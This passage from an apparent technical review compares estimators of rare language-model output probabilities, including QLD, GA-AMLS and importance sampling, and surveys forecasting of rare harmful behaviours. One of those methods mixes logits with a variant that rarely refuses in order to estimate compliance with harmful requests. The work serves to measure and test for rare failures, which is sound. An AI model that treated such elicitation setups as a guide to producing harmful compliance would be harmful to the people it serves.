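The reference values have sampling errors of about 48% at $10^{-9}$ and 15% at $10^{-8}$, so even a perfect estimator would have a nonzero score. Under either loss, a small error adds about half its square to the score, so the noise adds roughly 0.12 at $10^{-9}$ and 0.01 at $10^{-8}$, which is small compared with losses of 1.4 and more. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the noise also adds the same amount, on average, to every method's score.

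To check how reference error affected their results, Parulekar and Liu repeated their main comparisons without the targets that had fewer than 20 hits in the reference runs, and then without those that had fewer than 50. Among targets with 50 to 199 hits, where the reference error is at most about 14%, QLD's near-symmetric losses were still 73, 51 and 45, so its large errors are not an artefact of the reference values. Removing the noisiest targets did change some close comparisons between QLD and GA-AMLS.

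The selection of targets also makes the reference values at the bottom of the range slightly too high on average. A token qualified if its *measured* probability was at least $10^{-9}$, which means at least 5 hits. A token with a true probability of $5\times10^{-10}$ would reach 5 hits by luck about 7% of the time, and its reference value would then be at least twice the truth. Some tokens with true probabilities just above the limit got fewer than 5 hits and were excluded. The high reference values make an accurate estimate look like an underestimate and make QLD's overestimates look a little smaller than they are.

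## Why do the independence assumptions fail, and do they fail more in deeper models?

QLD's raw estimates are mostly too high, and repeated runs give nearly the same errors. The error most likely comes from the step that pairs one input's part along $d$ with another input's remainder. Whitening makes an input's two parts uncorrelated, but QLD treats them as independent, which is a much stronger property.

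### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Two quantities $a$ and $b$ are independent if

$$\mathbb{E}[f(a)\,g(b)]=\mathbb{E}[f(a)]\;\mathbb{E}[g(b)]$$

for all functions $f$ and $g$. They are uncorrelated if this holds in the single case $f(a)=a$, $g(b)=b$. For a rare output, the functions that matter are those that equal 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it, and zero correlation says almost nothing about them. Wu and Hilton accordingly describe it as only a first step towards independence.

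Suppose $a$ is a standard normal number and a coin toss decides whether $b$ equals $a$ or $-a$. Their correlation is zero because the two cases cancel. Both numbers exceed 4 with probability $1.6\times10^{-5}$, half the probability that $a$ exceeds 4. If $a$ and $b$ were independent, the probability would be $1.0\times10^{-9}$, about 16,000 times lower.

Zero correlation does imply independence when the activation is jointly Gaussian. The density of a whitened Gaussian vector is proportional to

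$$e^{-|u|^2/2}=e^{-u_1^2/2}\,e^{-u_2^2/2}\cdots,$$

which is a product with one factor per coordinate, so no coordinate carries information about another. It isn't enough for each coordinate to be normal separately. In the coin example both numbers are normal, but the pair always lies on one of two diagonal lines, which no joint Gaussian with zero correlation does.

Independence can also imply normality, because QLD uses a different direction $d$ for each target. If the split were exactly independent for two targets whose directions are neither parallel nor perpendicular, the activation's components in the plane of those directions would have to be normal, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Exact independence for every target would therefore bring back much of the Gaussian assumption that QLD was designed to avoid. Wu describes the activations in these experiments as highly non-Gaussian, so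 for most targets the independence is probably only approximate. The theorem doesn't give the size of the resulting error.

### How a shared scale misleads recombination

A simple way for uncorrelated quantities to be dependent is to share a scale. Suppose each input has a scale $S$, which is 3 on 1% of inputs and 1 on the rest, and let $a=S z_1$ and $b=S z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normals. The correlation between $a$ and $b$ is zero, because the sign of $z_1$ is independent of everything else. (Both have a variance of 1.08. Whitening would divide each by 1.04, which makes no difference here.)

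On 0.094% of inputs $a$ exceeds 4, and the same is true of $b$. But among the inputs where $a$ exceeds 4, $b$ does so 8.8% of the time, because 97% of those inputs have the large scale. This is tail dependence, the tendency of two quantities to be extreme together. (Textbooks often reserve the term for dependence that persists at arbitrarily high thresholds. Here it would fade eventually, but too slowly to help.)

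Suppose the model outputs the target when $S z_1+S z_2$ exceeds 14.14. This threshold is 10 standard deviations from the mean on an ordinary input, so the sum practically never exceeds it. On a large-scale input, the threshold is only 3.33 standard deviations from the mean, and the sum exceeds it with probability $4.3\times10^{-4}$. Since 1% of inputs have the large scale, the true probability of the target is $4.3\times10^{-6}$.

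A large-scale $a$ and a large-scale $b$ occur together on one input in 100. Recombination breaks up most of these favourable pairs, so the two occur together in only one recombined pair in 10,000. Mixed pairs, with one part of each scale, add a little, bringing the total estimate to $1.2\times10^{-7}$, which is 36 times too low.

The same scale can also push the estimate up. Suppose the target's part of the logit difference is $S z$ and the competitors' lead is $5S$. These are uncorrelated too. The target has the highest logit when $S z>5S$, where the scale cancels, so the true probability is the chance that $z$ exceeds 5, or $2.9\times10^{-7}$.

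In the recombined data, the scale doesn't cancel. About 1% of pairs combine the target's part from a large-scale input with the lead from an ordinary one. In those pairs, the target's part has a standard deviation of 3 and needs to exceed only 5, which happens 4.8% of the time. The estimate is therefore about $4.7\times10^{-4}$, which is 1,650 times too high.

The overestimate also grows as the target gets rarer. Changing the factor 5 to make the target more or less likely gives:

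| True probability | Recombined estimate | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | $7.8\times10^{-4}$ | 78 times |
| $10^{-7}$ | $4.1\times10^{-4}$ | 4,100 times |
| $10^{-9}$ | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ | 230,000 times |

The estimate hardly responds to the target's true rarity, because nearly all of it comes from mismatched pairs that no real input produces.

With a single competitor, QLD's choice of $d$ would avoid both errors, because QLD would reduce to naive sampling, which is unbiased but useless at these probabilities. But there are 48,261 competitors, so the remainder and its dependence on $a$ usually matter.

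For an infinite sample, the error of recombination has an exact expression. Write $I(b)$ for the interval of values of $a$ with which the target wins, given the remainder $b$. Then

$$\text{estimate}-\text{truth}=\mathbb{E}_b\bigl[\Pr(a\in I(b))-\Pr(a\in I(b)\mid b)\bigr].$$

QLD already computes $a$ and the interval for every sampled input, so a tester could check for some kinds of dependence with almost no extra computation. In the example where the scale multiplies the competitors' lead, $a$ is uncorrelated with the lower end of its interval, but $a^2$ has a correlation of 0.39 with it. In 65,536 samples of independent quantities, a correlation would rarely be more than 0.01 from zero, so dependence this strong would be obvious long before the target appeared. But a tester would miss dependence that arose only on one input in a million.

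### Where a shared scale could come from

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so a transformer can vary this common scale without changing its output at temperature 0. Some larger models seem to use the scale to control how confident their predictions are. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mainly into directions the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, so they barely change any logit directly. But they make the activation longer, and LayerNorm, the final rescaling step, then shrinks everything else in it.

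*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that switching off the three strongest neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Medium changed the spread of probability over possible next tokens far more than it changed the prediction loss, and had little effect on which token the model predicted. This resembles the example in which the scale cancels. If QLD took the target's part from an input with a large scale and the remainder from one with a small scale, it would count a difference in confidence as a chance for the target to win. This might explain QLD's overestimates, but it has not been established. The experiments on these neurons used models other than the test bed, and an effect as large as the one in the example would require the scale to vary a good deal between inputs.

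LayerNorm also creates dependence by fixing the activation's length. The squared entries must then add up to a constant, so a large component in one direction leaves less for the others. The effect would be large in two dimensions. For a point chosen at random on a circle of radius 1, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, but their sum can never exceed 1.41. If the two coordinates come from separate random points, their sum exceeds 1.5 in 8.5% of pairs.

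With 512 equally important dimensions, the effect is small. A component of 5 standard deviations accounts for 25 of the 512 units of squared length and shortens the remainder by 2.4%. The effect could be larger if a few directions contributed most of the length. Parulekar and Liu avoid the constraint in their estimator by working with the vector before LayerNorm.

### What outlier dimensions in larger models imply

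Parulekar and Liu suspect that outliers cause the failure. They cite research on large models in which a few coordinates of the internal vectors are far larger than the rest, and they found that a few dimensions also vary much more than the others in the test bed's models. Whitening evened out the variances, but they note that equal variances don't establish independence.

An extreme coordinate is a problem for QLD only if its variation depends on other coordinates in a way that correlation misses. If the coordinate is large but constant, subtracting the mean removes it. If it merely varies a lot, whitening rescales it.

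Massive activations, the most extreme kind of outlier, probably matter least. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found single values thousands of times larger than the median. In LLaMA2-7B the largest averaged 2,557 in magnitude, with a standard deviation of only 141. Replacing the massive values with their averages barely changed the model's performance, while setting them to zero severely damaged it, so they act as constants. They also occur on particular tokens, such as the first one or a full stop, and diminish in the last few layers, whereas QLD uses only the final activation at the last position.

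The origin of massive activations is more relevant to tail dependence. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced their onset to one number in the input to a particular layer. When that number enters an extreme range, several output coordinates become huge at once. So a single internal value can make several others extreme together, although this happens earlier in the network than where QLD operates. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that outliers act as context-dependent scaling factors, but it describes the scaling of attention.

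Other outliers are more widespread. *LLM.int8()* (2022) studied models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that in models above a certain size, dimensions with large values appear in every layer and at about 75% of token positions. Such outliers can reach the final activation. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions per model, out of several thousand. It counted a dimension as an outlier if its typical size was among the most extreme 1% of all values.

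In most of these models, the outlier dimensions push the output towards common tokens such as "the", though three of the eight (OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and StableLM-12B) often deviated from this pattern. In Pythia-12B, 36 outlier dimensions add about as much to the logits of the tokens they promote as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. Switching off these 36 dimensions increased the number of different tokens the model predicted on the test data from 7,504 to 11,116.

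Outlier dimensions matter for rare targets because the strongest competitors of a rare token are often common tokens. Macocco and colleagues found that when a common token would be inappropriate, the remaining dimensions outweigh the outlier dimensions' push towards it. Suppose the push varies between inputs and the counterweight varies with it. Recombination could then pair a strong counterweight from one input with a weak push from another, and a rare token would have the highest logit far more often than it does on real inputs. If the push is nearly constant, this mismatch cannot arise. Measurements so far show that outlier dimensions are large and favour common tokens, which is not enough to tell whether they would bias QLD.

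### Evidence of bias in QLD

Wu and Hilton found that QLD's loss levels off as the number of samples grows, and that it remains worse than that of importance sampling. The natural explanation is that the parts are dependent, which more samples can't fix. If noise were the main source of error, more samples would keep helping. A poor direction $d$ would slow the improvement but not stop it, since any split works with enough samples when the parts are independent. Over a limited range of sample sizes, though, very slow improvement could look like a plateau.

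The bias that remains at the plateau varies from token to token, since Wu and Hilton's fit had already corrected for consistent overestimation. Knowing QLD's average bias therefore wouldn't be enough to remove it.

The table shows how QLD's error depends on rarity. It gives Parulekar and Liu's raw scores, measured by near-symmetric SPB loss, for targets grouped by reference probability.

| Reference probability | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
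|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2$ to $4.7\times10^{-9}$ | 139 | 108 | 95 |
| $4.7\times10^{-9}$ to $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | 96 | 76 | 72 |
| $1.2$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$ | 73 | 51 | 45 |
| $4.7\times10^{-8}$ to $4.7\times10^{-7}$ | 34 | 36 | 33 |
| above $4.7\times10^{-7}$ | 14 | 15 | 10 |

On all three models, QLD's loss rises with each rarer group of targets. On the 1-layer model, the loss is the same as it would be if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 80 in the most common group and about 5,000 in the rarest.

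The cancelling scale produces overestimates that grow as the target gets rarer, but other kinds of dependence would too. A recombined estimate will be too high whenever real inputs that raise the target's part also tend to raise the threshold it must exceed. The rarer the target, the larger the share of the estimate that can come from mismatched pairs. The loss by rarity is therefore much stronger evidence of dependence in general than of any one mechanism.

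A small piece of evidence also suggests that the activations themselves have shared tails. When testing their own estimator on *hex* inputs with the 2-layer model, Parulekar and Liu replaced a distribution with independent coordinates with one whose coordinates tend to be extreme together. The proportion of estimates at least a thousand times too low fell from 8%, or one of the 12 target tokens, to zero.

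### Three scores, three answers about depth

Measurements are mixed on whether the independence assumption fails more in deeper models. It might, because each extra layer can add dependence between different parts of the activation.

| Measure of QLD's accuracy | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best constant's Itakura–Saito loss removed, after the fit (higher is better) | 32% | 19% | 18% |
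| Raw near-symmetric SPB loss (lower is better) | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Raw asymmetric SPB loss, $\alpha=2$ (lower is better) | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |

QLD gets worse with depth by Wu and Hilton's measure, mostly between one and two layers, but it improves with each increase in depth when measured by the near-symmetric loss. It does best on the 1-layer model and worst on the 2-layer model when measured by the asymmetric loss.

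The asymmetric scores are the easiest to discount, because their order (8, 2,017, 857) may depend on a handful of targets among nearly 6,000. The *hex* distribution supplies 90% of the total on the 2-layer model and 98% on the 4-layer model. At $\alpha=2$, an estimate of zero for a target with a probability of $7.7\times10^{-7}$ adds a penalty of about 2.3 million. Averaged over the 159 *hex* targets of the 2-layer model, that one penalty would account for the entire *hex* score of about 14,600. On the 4-layer model, one zero for a target with a probability of $3\times10^{-7}$ would be enough. Without *hex*, the averages are 5, 215 and 15, and a single zero in each of two other distributions could explain most of the 215.

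The near-symmetric improvement is spread much more evenly across input distributions. QLD's loss is lower on the 4-layer model than on the 1-layer model for all eight distributions, although from two layers to four it falls clearly for only four of them. Most of the gain is on targets rarer than about $5\times10^{-8}$, where the errors are largest. The gain isn't caused by the 4-layer model having easier targets, since with the 1-layer model's mix of rarities, QLD's average loss on it would be 48 instead of 47.

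The raw loss and the fitted scores still disagree, but they could both be right. Suppose QLD's estimates were much too high on the 1-layer model, but by a similar factor for most targets, while on the 4-layer model they were closer on average but the factor varied more. QLD would then have a lower raw loss on the 4-layer model, but a better score on the 1-layer model once the fit removed the common factor. In that case, the typical error would be smaller in the deeper model but harder to correct, because it would vary more between targets.

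The difference could also come from an error in the code. Wu and Hilton computed their scores before the search for the shortest accepting vector was corrected, and the error may have affected the three models unequally. Fitted scores from the corrected code for each depth would distinguish the two explanations.

Even the improvement in raw scores doesn't show that the two parts are closer to independent in the 4-layer model. When $a$ alone decides the output, QLD has no bias, however dependent the parts are. If the 4-layer model is closer to that case, QLD's estimates would improve without any change in the dependence. GLD makes no split, but it removes only 5%, 3% and 5% of the constant's loss at one, two and four layers, which is too little to show a trend.

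### Importance sampling and depth

The clearest change with depth is in how the two importance sampling methods compare. ITGIS, which scores input tokens separately, does better than MHIS on the 1-layer model, with a fitted loss of 1.37 against 1.55. The two are about level on the 2-layer model, and ITGIS does worse on the 4-layer model, with a loss of 1.92 against 1.48. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which only MHIS can take into account and which they expect to matter more in larger models.

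This reversal doesn't depend on the fit. In Parulekar and Liu's raw near-symmetric scores, ITGIS's loss roughly triples from the one-layer model to the four-layer model, while MHIS's falls by a sixth. ITGIS has the lower loss on six of the eight distributions in both the one-layer and two-layer models, but on only two in the four-layer model.

It is less certain that interactions are the reason. On *icl*, where the model can use an earlier part of the input to complete a later one, ITGIS scores 38, 26 and 940 with one, two and four layers. If interactions grew steadily with depth, that wouldn't by itself predict the best result at two layers and a far worse one at four. Tuning may also have contributed. On *hex* with the 4-layer model, where ITGIS has its worst raw score, Wu and Hilton's search for the sampling temperature ended at the edge of the range they tried.

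The decline of ITGIS concerns additivity across input tokens, which is a different assumption from QLD's. A network could become less additive with depth while its final activation became easier to split, and the raw scores are compatible with that.

### What three small models can show

There is one trained model at each depth. Testing on eight distributions and thousands of targets reduces the uncertainty about how QLD performs on these models, but the results don't show how much its performance would differ on, say, another 2-layer model trained from a different random start. If depth had no effect and the three scores differed only by luck, they would still consistently rise or fall with depth one time in three. The consistency across distributions doesn't change this, because all eight were tested on the same three models.

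The models also have the same width, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of having more activation dimensions. A model with several thousand dimensions, a few dozen of them outliers, could bias QLD more than any of these models does, or in the opposite direction. Parulekar and Liu say it is untested whether their own estimator's pattern of errors persists at modern scale, and QLD's scores come from the same three models.

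## Can a better model of the activations replace the independence assumption?

QLD recombines parts of real activations, and dependence between those parts biases its estimates. Parulekar and Liu's estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), instead uses an explicit probability distribution for the whole activation and computes how much of it lies where the target token has the highest logit. A tester can replace this distribution with a better one without changing the rest of the method. But the distribution they chose still assumes independence among all 512 whitened coordinates, whereas QLD assumes it between two parts of the activation.

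### A heavier-tailed model of the activation

Like QLD, GA-AMLS begins by running the model on 65,536 random inputs and whitening the activations. It takes them from just before LayerNorm and models each whitened coordinate $u$ as a Student-t variable, with density

$$f(u)\propto\left(1+\frac{u^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The degrees of freedom $\nu$ set how heavy the tails are. As $\nu$ grows, the distribution approaches a normal one. Parulekar and Liu used $\nu=5$. A variable with this distribution exceeds its mean by more than 5 standard deviations about once in 1,500 draws, while a normal variable does so once in 3.5 million. Under the independence assumption, the density of a whole activation is the product of the 512 separate densities.

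The sampled activations determine only the mean and covariance used in the whitening. Parulekar and Liu chose the Student-t shape by tuning on 100 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. On those tokens, replacing the Student-t with a Gaussian multiplied the loss by about 5 in the median case.

### Raising the threshold in stages

There is no simple formula for the share of this distribution in which the target wins, and drawing from it at random would take about as many draws as naive sampling. GA-AMLS therefore replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Write $s$ for the logit difference, and choose rising thresholds $L_0=-\infty<L_1<\dots<L_K=0$. Then

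$$\Pr[s\ge0]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr[s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}].$$

This is multilevel splitting, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) traces back to Kahn and Harris in 1951. The 2018 paper applied it to the inputs of image classifiers. Parulekar and Liu apply it to activations instead because words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts.

For a given target token, the procedure is:

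1. Pick 2,000 of the whitened activations at random. These are the particles.
2. Compute the logit difference for each particle and set the threshold so that the top 40% are above it. If that would put the threshold above zero, set it to zero.
3. Record the share of particles that survive, discard the others, and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 particles again.
4. Move every particle 900 small random steps, without letting any fall below the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
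5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply all the survival rates.

In the GLD example, the logit difference for the token "tree" had a mean of $-12$ and a standard deviation of 2.4. If this difference is normal under the fitted distribution, the stages would go roughly as follows.

| Stage | Threshold | Survival rate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
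| 2 | −9.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −8.3 | 0.40 | 0.064 |
| 10 | −3.1 | 0.40 | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| 16 | −0.2 | 0.40 | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| 17 | 0 | 0.67 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |

Hundreds of particles survive every stage, so each rate is easy to measure. If the moves in step 4 made the particles fully independent, the final product would have a standard error of about 11%. Random sampling from the fitted distribution would need around 280 million draws to match that.

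### What the gradient does

The moves in step 4 use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). It proposes

$$u'=u+h\,\nabla\log\pi(u)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $\pi$ is the fitted density, $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard normal noise. If $u'$ is below the current threshold, the particle stays where it is. Otherwise, MALA accepts or rejects the move by a rule that keeps the particles distributed according to $\pi$ above the threshold.

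The gradient is that of the fitted density rather than the logits, so it pulls particles back towards typical activations, and only the rising threshold moves them towards the target token. For a Student-t coordinate with $\nu=5$, the pull is $-6u/(5+u^2)$. At $u=5$ this is $-1$, whereas a standard Gaussian would give $-5$, so heavy tails let a particle stay at extreme values.

The moves seem to work. In tuning, a version with unguided moves had about twice the loss, even with twice as many steps. Parulekar and Liu found that a particle's logit difference barely depends on its earlier values after tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 available. This held even in runs whose final estimates were far too low, which suggests that the fitted distribution caused those errors.

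In its ideal form, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under the fitted distribution, but the fit can be wrong. Like QLD's recombination, the fitted distribution can also yield activations that no input produces.

### Scores beside QLD's

The table gives the average SPB losses on the test bed, from raw estimates.

| Loss | Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
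| Near-symmetric ($\alpha=1.5$) | GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| | QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Asymmetric ($\alpha=2$) | GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| | QLD | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |

GA-AMLS has a lower near-symmetric loss than QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. The four exceptions are *hex* and *english* on the 2- and 4-layer models. *hex* raises GA-AMLS's average loss the most. With the 2-layer model, GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 on *hex*, against 66 for QLD. Without *hex*, GA-AMLS's averages would be 15, 19 and 12, against 69, 52 and 47 for QLD.

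Under the asymmetric loss, QLD wins in all 24. GA-AMLS has less overall bias, but its errors vary more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu measured the standard deviation of the error across tokens at 0.7 to 3.1 in base-10 logarithms, depending on the model and input distribution. A deviation of 3.1 is a factor of more than 1,000. A few severe underestimates are enough to greatly increase the average asymmetric loss.

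An estimator would average 17 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110, and 51 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 750. Guessing $10^{-7}$ for every target does better than QLD and would also do better than GA-AMLS on all three models, though the guess again benefits from knowledge of the range of the answers.

### Where the advantage lies

Parulekar and Liu conclude that GA-AMLS is most useful for the rarest targets. The table below shows its near-symmetric losses, grouped by target rarity. The last column gives the calculated loss for an estimator that always returns zero, assuming that the targets in each group are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

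| Reference probability | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2$ to $4.7\times10^{-9}$ | 18 | 18 | 19 | 50 |
| $4.7\times10^{-9}$ to $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | 19 | 17 | 16 | 90 |
| $1.2$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$ | 16 | 21 | 12 | 160 |
| $4.7\times10^{-8}$ to $4.7\times10^{-7}$ | 21 | 28 | 20 | 430 |
| above $4.7\times10^{-7}$ | 13 | 89 | 31 | 1,700 |

In the rarest group, QLD's losses were between 95 and 139, so GA-AMLS did much better. But an estimator that always returned zero would also beat QLD there, because the SPB penalty for a zero is lowest for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS tends to underestimate and QLD to overestimate, so the loss penalizes GA-AMLS's typical errors less in this group than in the others. The low penalty doesn't fully explain the lead, since 18 is well below 50, and GA-AMLS also had a lower squared error between logarithms than QLD on all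 three models.

The advantage of GA-AMLS shrank when Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with few hits in the reference runs. Pooling their results for targets with at least 50 hits still gives GA-AMLS a clearly lower average loss than QLD on the 1-layer model (17 vs. 37) and a slightly lower one on the 4-layer model (23 vs. 27), but a higher one on the 2-layer model (51 vs. 31).

Removing targets with few hits removes the rare targets along with the noise, leaving the range where QLD overestimates least, so this result doesn't show that noise produced the original lead. Among targets with 50 to 199 hits, where the noise is modest, GA-AMLS was still well ahead on every model. How the two methods compare overall depends mostly on how many of the targets are very rare.

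GA-AMLS also requires a lot of computation. Each target takes about 13 to 23 stages, depending on its probability, and each stage moves 2,000 particles 900 times. That is 23 to 41 million evaluations of the logit difference, each of which needs all 48,262 logits. Parulekar and Liu report that each target takes roughly 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as QLD and 300 to 400 times as long to run. GA-AMLS is also 3 to 7 times slower than importance sampling. These evaluations don't require running the full model again, so GA-AMLS would compare better with importance sampling on a much deeper model.

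### How much depends on the tails

Parulekar and Liu's test with 12 *hex* tokens on the 2-layer model, in which a Gaussian did so badly, also covered Student-t distributions with different degrees of freedom. With one run of GA-AMLS per token, the results were:

| Degrees of freedom | Share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low | Tokens out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 (the default) | 8% | 1 |
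| 10 | 50% | 6 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 92% | 11 |

The version with shared tails, which reduced the 8% at 5 degrees of freedom to zero, draws all 512 coordinates from a normal distribution and then divides them all by the same random number. When that number is small, every coordinate tends to be large.

The evidence for the shared tail is suggestive at best. With 12 tokens, the difference between 8% and 0% is a single token, and even zero failures out of 12 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%. The difference between 0 and 11 failures is much too large to be luck, so the shape of the fitted distribution clearly matters on *hex*.

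The test also counts only underestimates, so a distribution with much too heavy tails would pass easily by overestimating the target's probability. Parulekar and Liu therefore call $\nu=5$ a tuned compromise, and the table doesn't show that $\nu=3$ would be better overall.

In the pseudocode for GA-AMLS, each Student-t coordinate has a scale of 1, which gives it a variance of $\nu/(\nu-2)$. At $\nu=5$ that is 1.67, whereas the real coordinates have a variance of 1 after whitening. Lowering $\nu$ therefore widens the whole distribution as well as making its tails heavier. If the target's lead depends about equally on many coordinates and the output lies 5 standard deviations out, the extra width alone would raise the estimate 13-fold at $\nu=10$, 190-fold at $\nu=5$ and 6,800-fold at $\nu=3$. If the tests followed the pseudocode, some of the improvement on *hex* could come from the extra width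 rather than the heavier tails. Repeating the tests with the variance held at 1 would separate the two effects.

The tails of single coordinates may matter less than they seem to, because the sum of many independent Student-t variables with similar weights is close to normal. With 512 of them and $\nu=5$, the chance that the sum exceeds 5 standard deviations is less than twice the normal value. If the coordinates share their tails, the sum is itself a Student-t variable, and the chance is about 2,300 times the normal value. A shared tail therefore makes extreme activations more likely in every direction, while independent tails do so mainly along the coordinate axes.

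Whitening also doesn't determine a unique set of axes, because any rotation of whitened coordinates leaves them uncorrelated with variance 1. A Gaussian and the shared-tail distribution keep the same form under rotation, but a product of separate Student-t densities does not. Two equally valid ways of whitening the same activations could therefore lead GA-AMLS to different estimates. This alone is a good reason to try the shared-tail version on the full benchmark.

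### What researchers do with larger models

All of these results come from models with at most four layers. Three studies of larger models do not use the distribution of activations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a large one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling from a modified model. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a 2026 forum post by Pernice and Aranguri, extrapolates across a series of models between the tested one and a less safe version of it.

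| Work | What is random | What is fitted |
|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS, for comparison | The input | A distribution of final activations |
| Jones and colleagues | The prompt | A line through the ten highest-risk prompts |
| *Estimating Tail Risks* | The answer to a fixed prompt | Only the settings of the modified model |
| Pernice and Aranguri | The answer to a fixed prompt | A line through the rates in the intermediate models |

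**Extreme value forecasts.** Jones and colleagues give each prompt an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the upper tails of most common distributions take one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form called Gumbel, in which the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$ eventually falls exponentially:

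$$\ln\Pr[\text{score}>\psi]\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line puts the top one in 100 at $p=10^{-8}$ and the top one in 1,000 at $p=10^{-6}$. The value of $-\ln p$ has fallen by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8, and extending the line reduces it by another quarter for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is then about $4\times10^{-4}$.

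Their comparison with a normal distribution is directly relevant to GLD. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts, using only the mean and standard deviation. They then used both this fit and the line through the top ten to forecast how many prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability when none, or almost none, had done so in the test. With 100 test prompts, the normal fit was typically wrong by a factor of about 2,000 and the line by a factor of about 7. With 1,000 test prompts, the line's error fell to a factor of about 6, but the normal fit's rose to about 11,000, presumably because it was extrapolating from the middle of a distribution whose tail had a different shape.

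Forecasting the single highest elicitation probability was harder. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000, for models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The line was typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for the normal fit. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and those from the normal fit were too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts depend on measuring very small values of $p$. Jones and colleagues mostly measured them by computing the probability of one specific answer, which takes a single run but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing.

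The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that the top ten already belong to the extreme tail. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method inherently tends to overpredict, which is safer than underpredicting. But the forecast can still be too low if the test misses a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate, and fitting a better curve doesn't solve this hidden-trigger problem.

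*Estimating Tail Risks* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model's own sampling leads to a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It draws answers from a version of the model altered to give harmful ones more often, then reweights them to correct for the alteration. It chooses the version with the least noisy estimates by searching over a few settings, such as the strength of the alteration. Because of the reweighting, the method needs no assumption about the shape of a tail.

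In experiments on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling and could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. But the reference values came from only 10,000 samples per prompt, which would contain one harmful answer on average at a probability of $10^{-4}$. The experiments could not confirm the smallest estimates, which are as low as $5\times10^{-12}$.

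Fixing the prompt also leaves out a large source of variation. Harmless-looking changes of wording shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case from $5\times10^{-12}$ to $1.5\times10^{-3}$. A tester who wants the risk over many users therefore needs a distribution of prompts as well. (More recently, Liu and colleagues have brought a relative of multilevel splitting to this setting. Their method samples only from the original model and keeps moving its budget to the partly written answers that look most likely to end in the rare event, so it needs neither a modified model nor a fitted distribution.)

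**Extrapolation across interpolated models.** Pernice and Aranguri mix the logits of two models at every token. At $\alpha=0$ the mixture is a variant of Qwen 3 4B that rarely refuses requests, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the original model. They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is fairly common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend it to $\alpha=1$. For example, if the rate were 10% at $\alpha=0.6$ and 1% at $\alpha=0.75$, the estimate for the original model would be about $2\times10^{-4}$.

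The straight line is observed, not derived from theory. The log-probability of a particular next token is a concave function of $\alpha$, meaning it bends downwards, because the mixed probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1. A line fitted in the middle and extended to $\alpha=1$ would then be too high. For a behaviour that many different answers can produce, the curve can bend either way.

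Pernice and Aranguri report that their method matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, but this figure measures how well the method ranks prompts. They took prompts that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method could pick out the ones the model complied with at least once in 100,000. A method could do this perfectly while getting every probability wrong by the same large factor. Their method also beat importance sampling, but they used a version that sampled directly from the less safe variant, without the search for good settings that *Estimating Tail Risks* relies on.

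## How do these estimators relate to heuristic arguments about neural networks?

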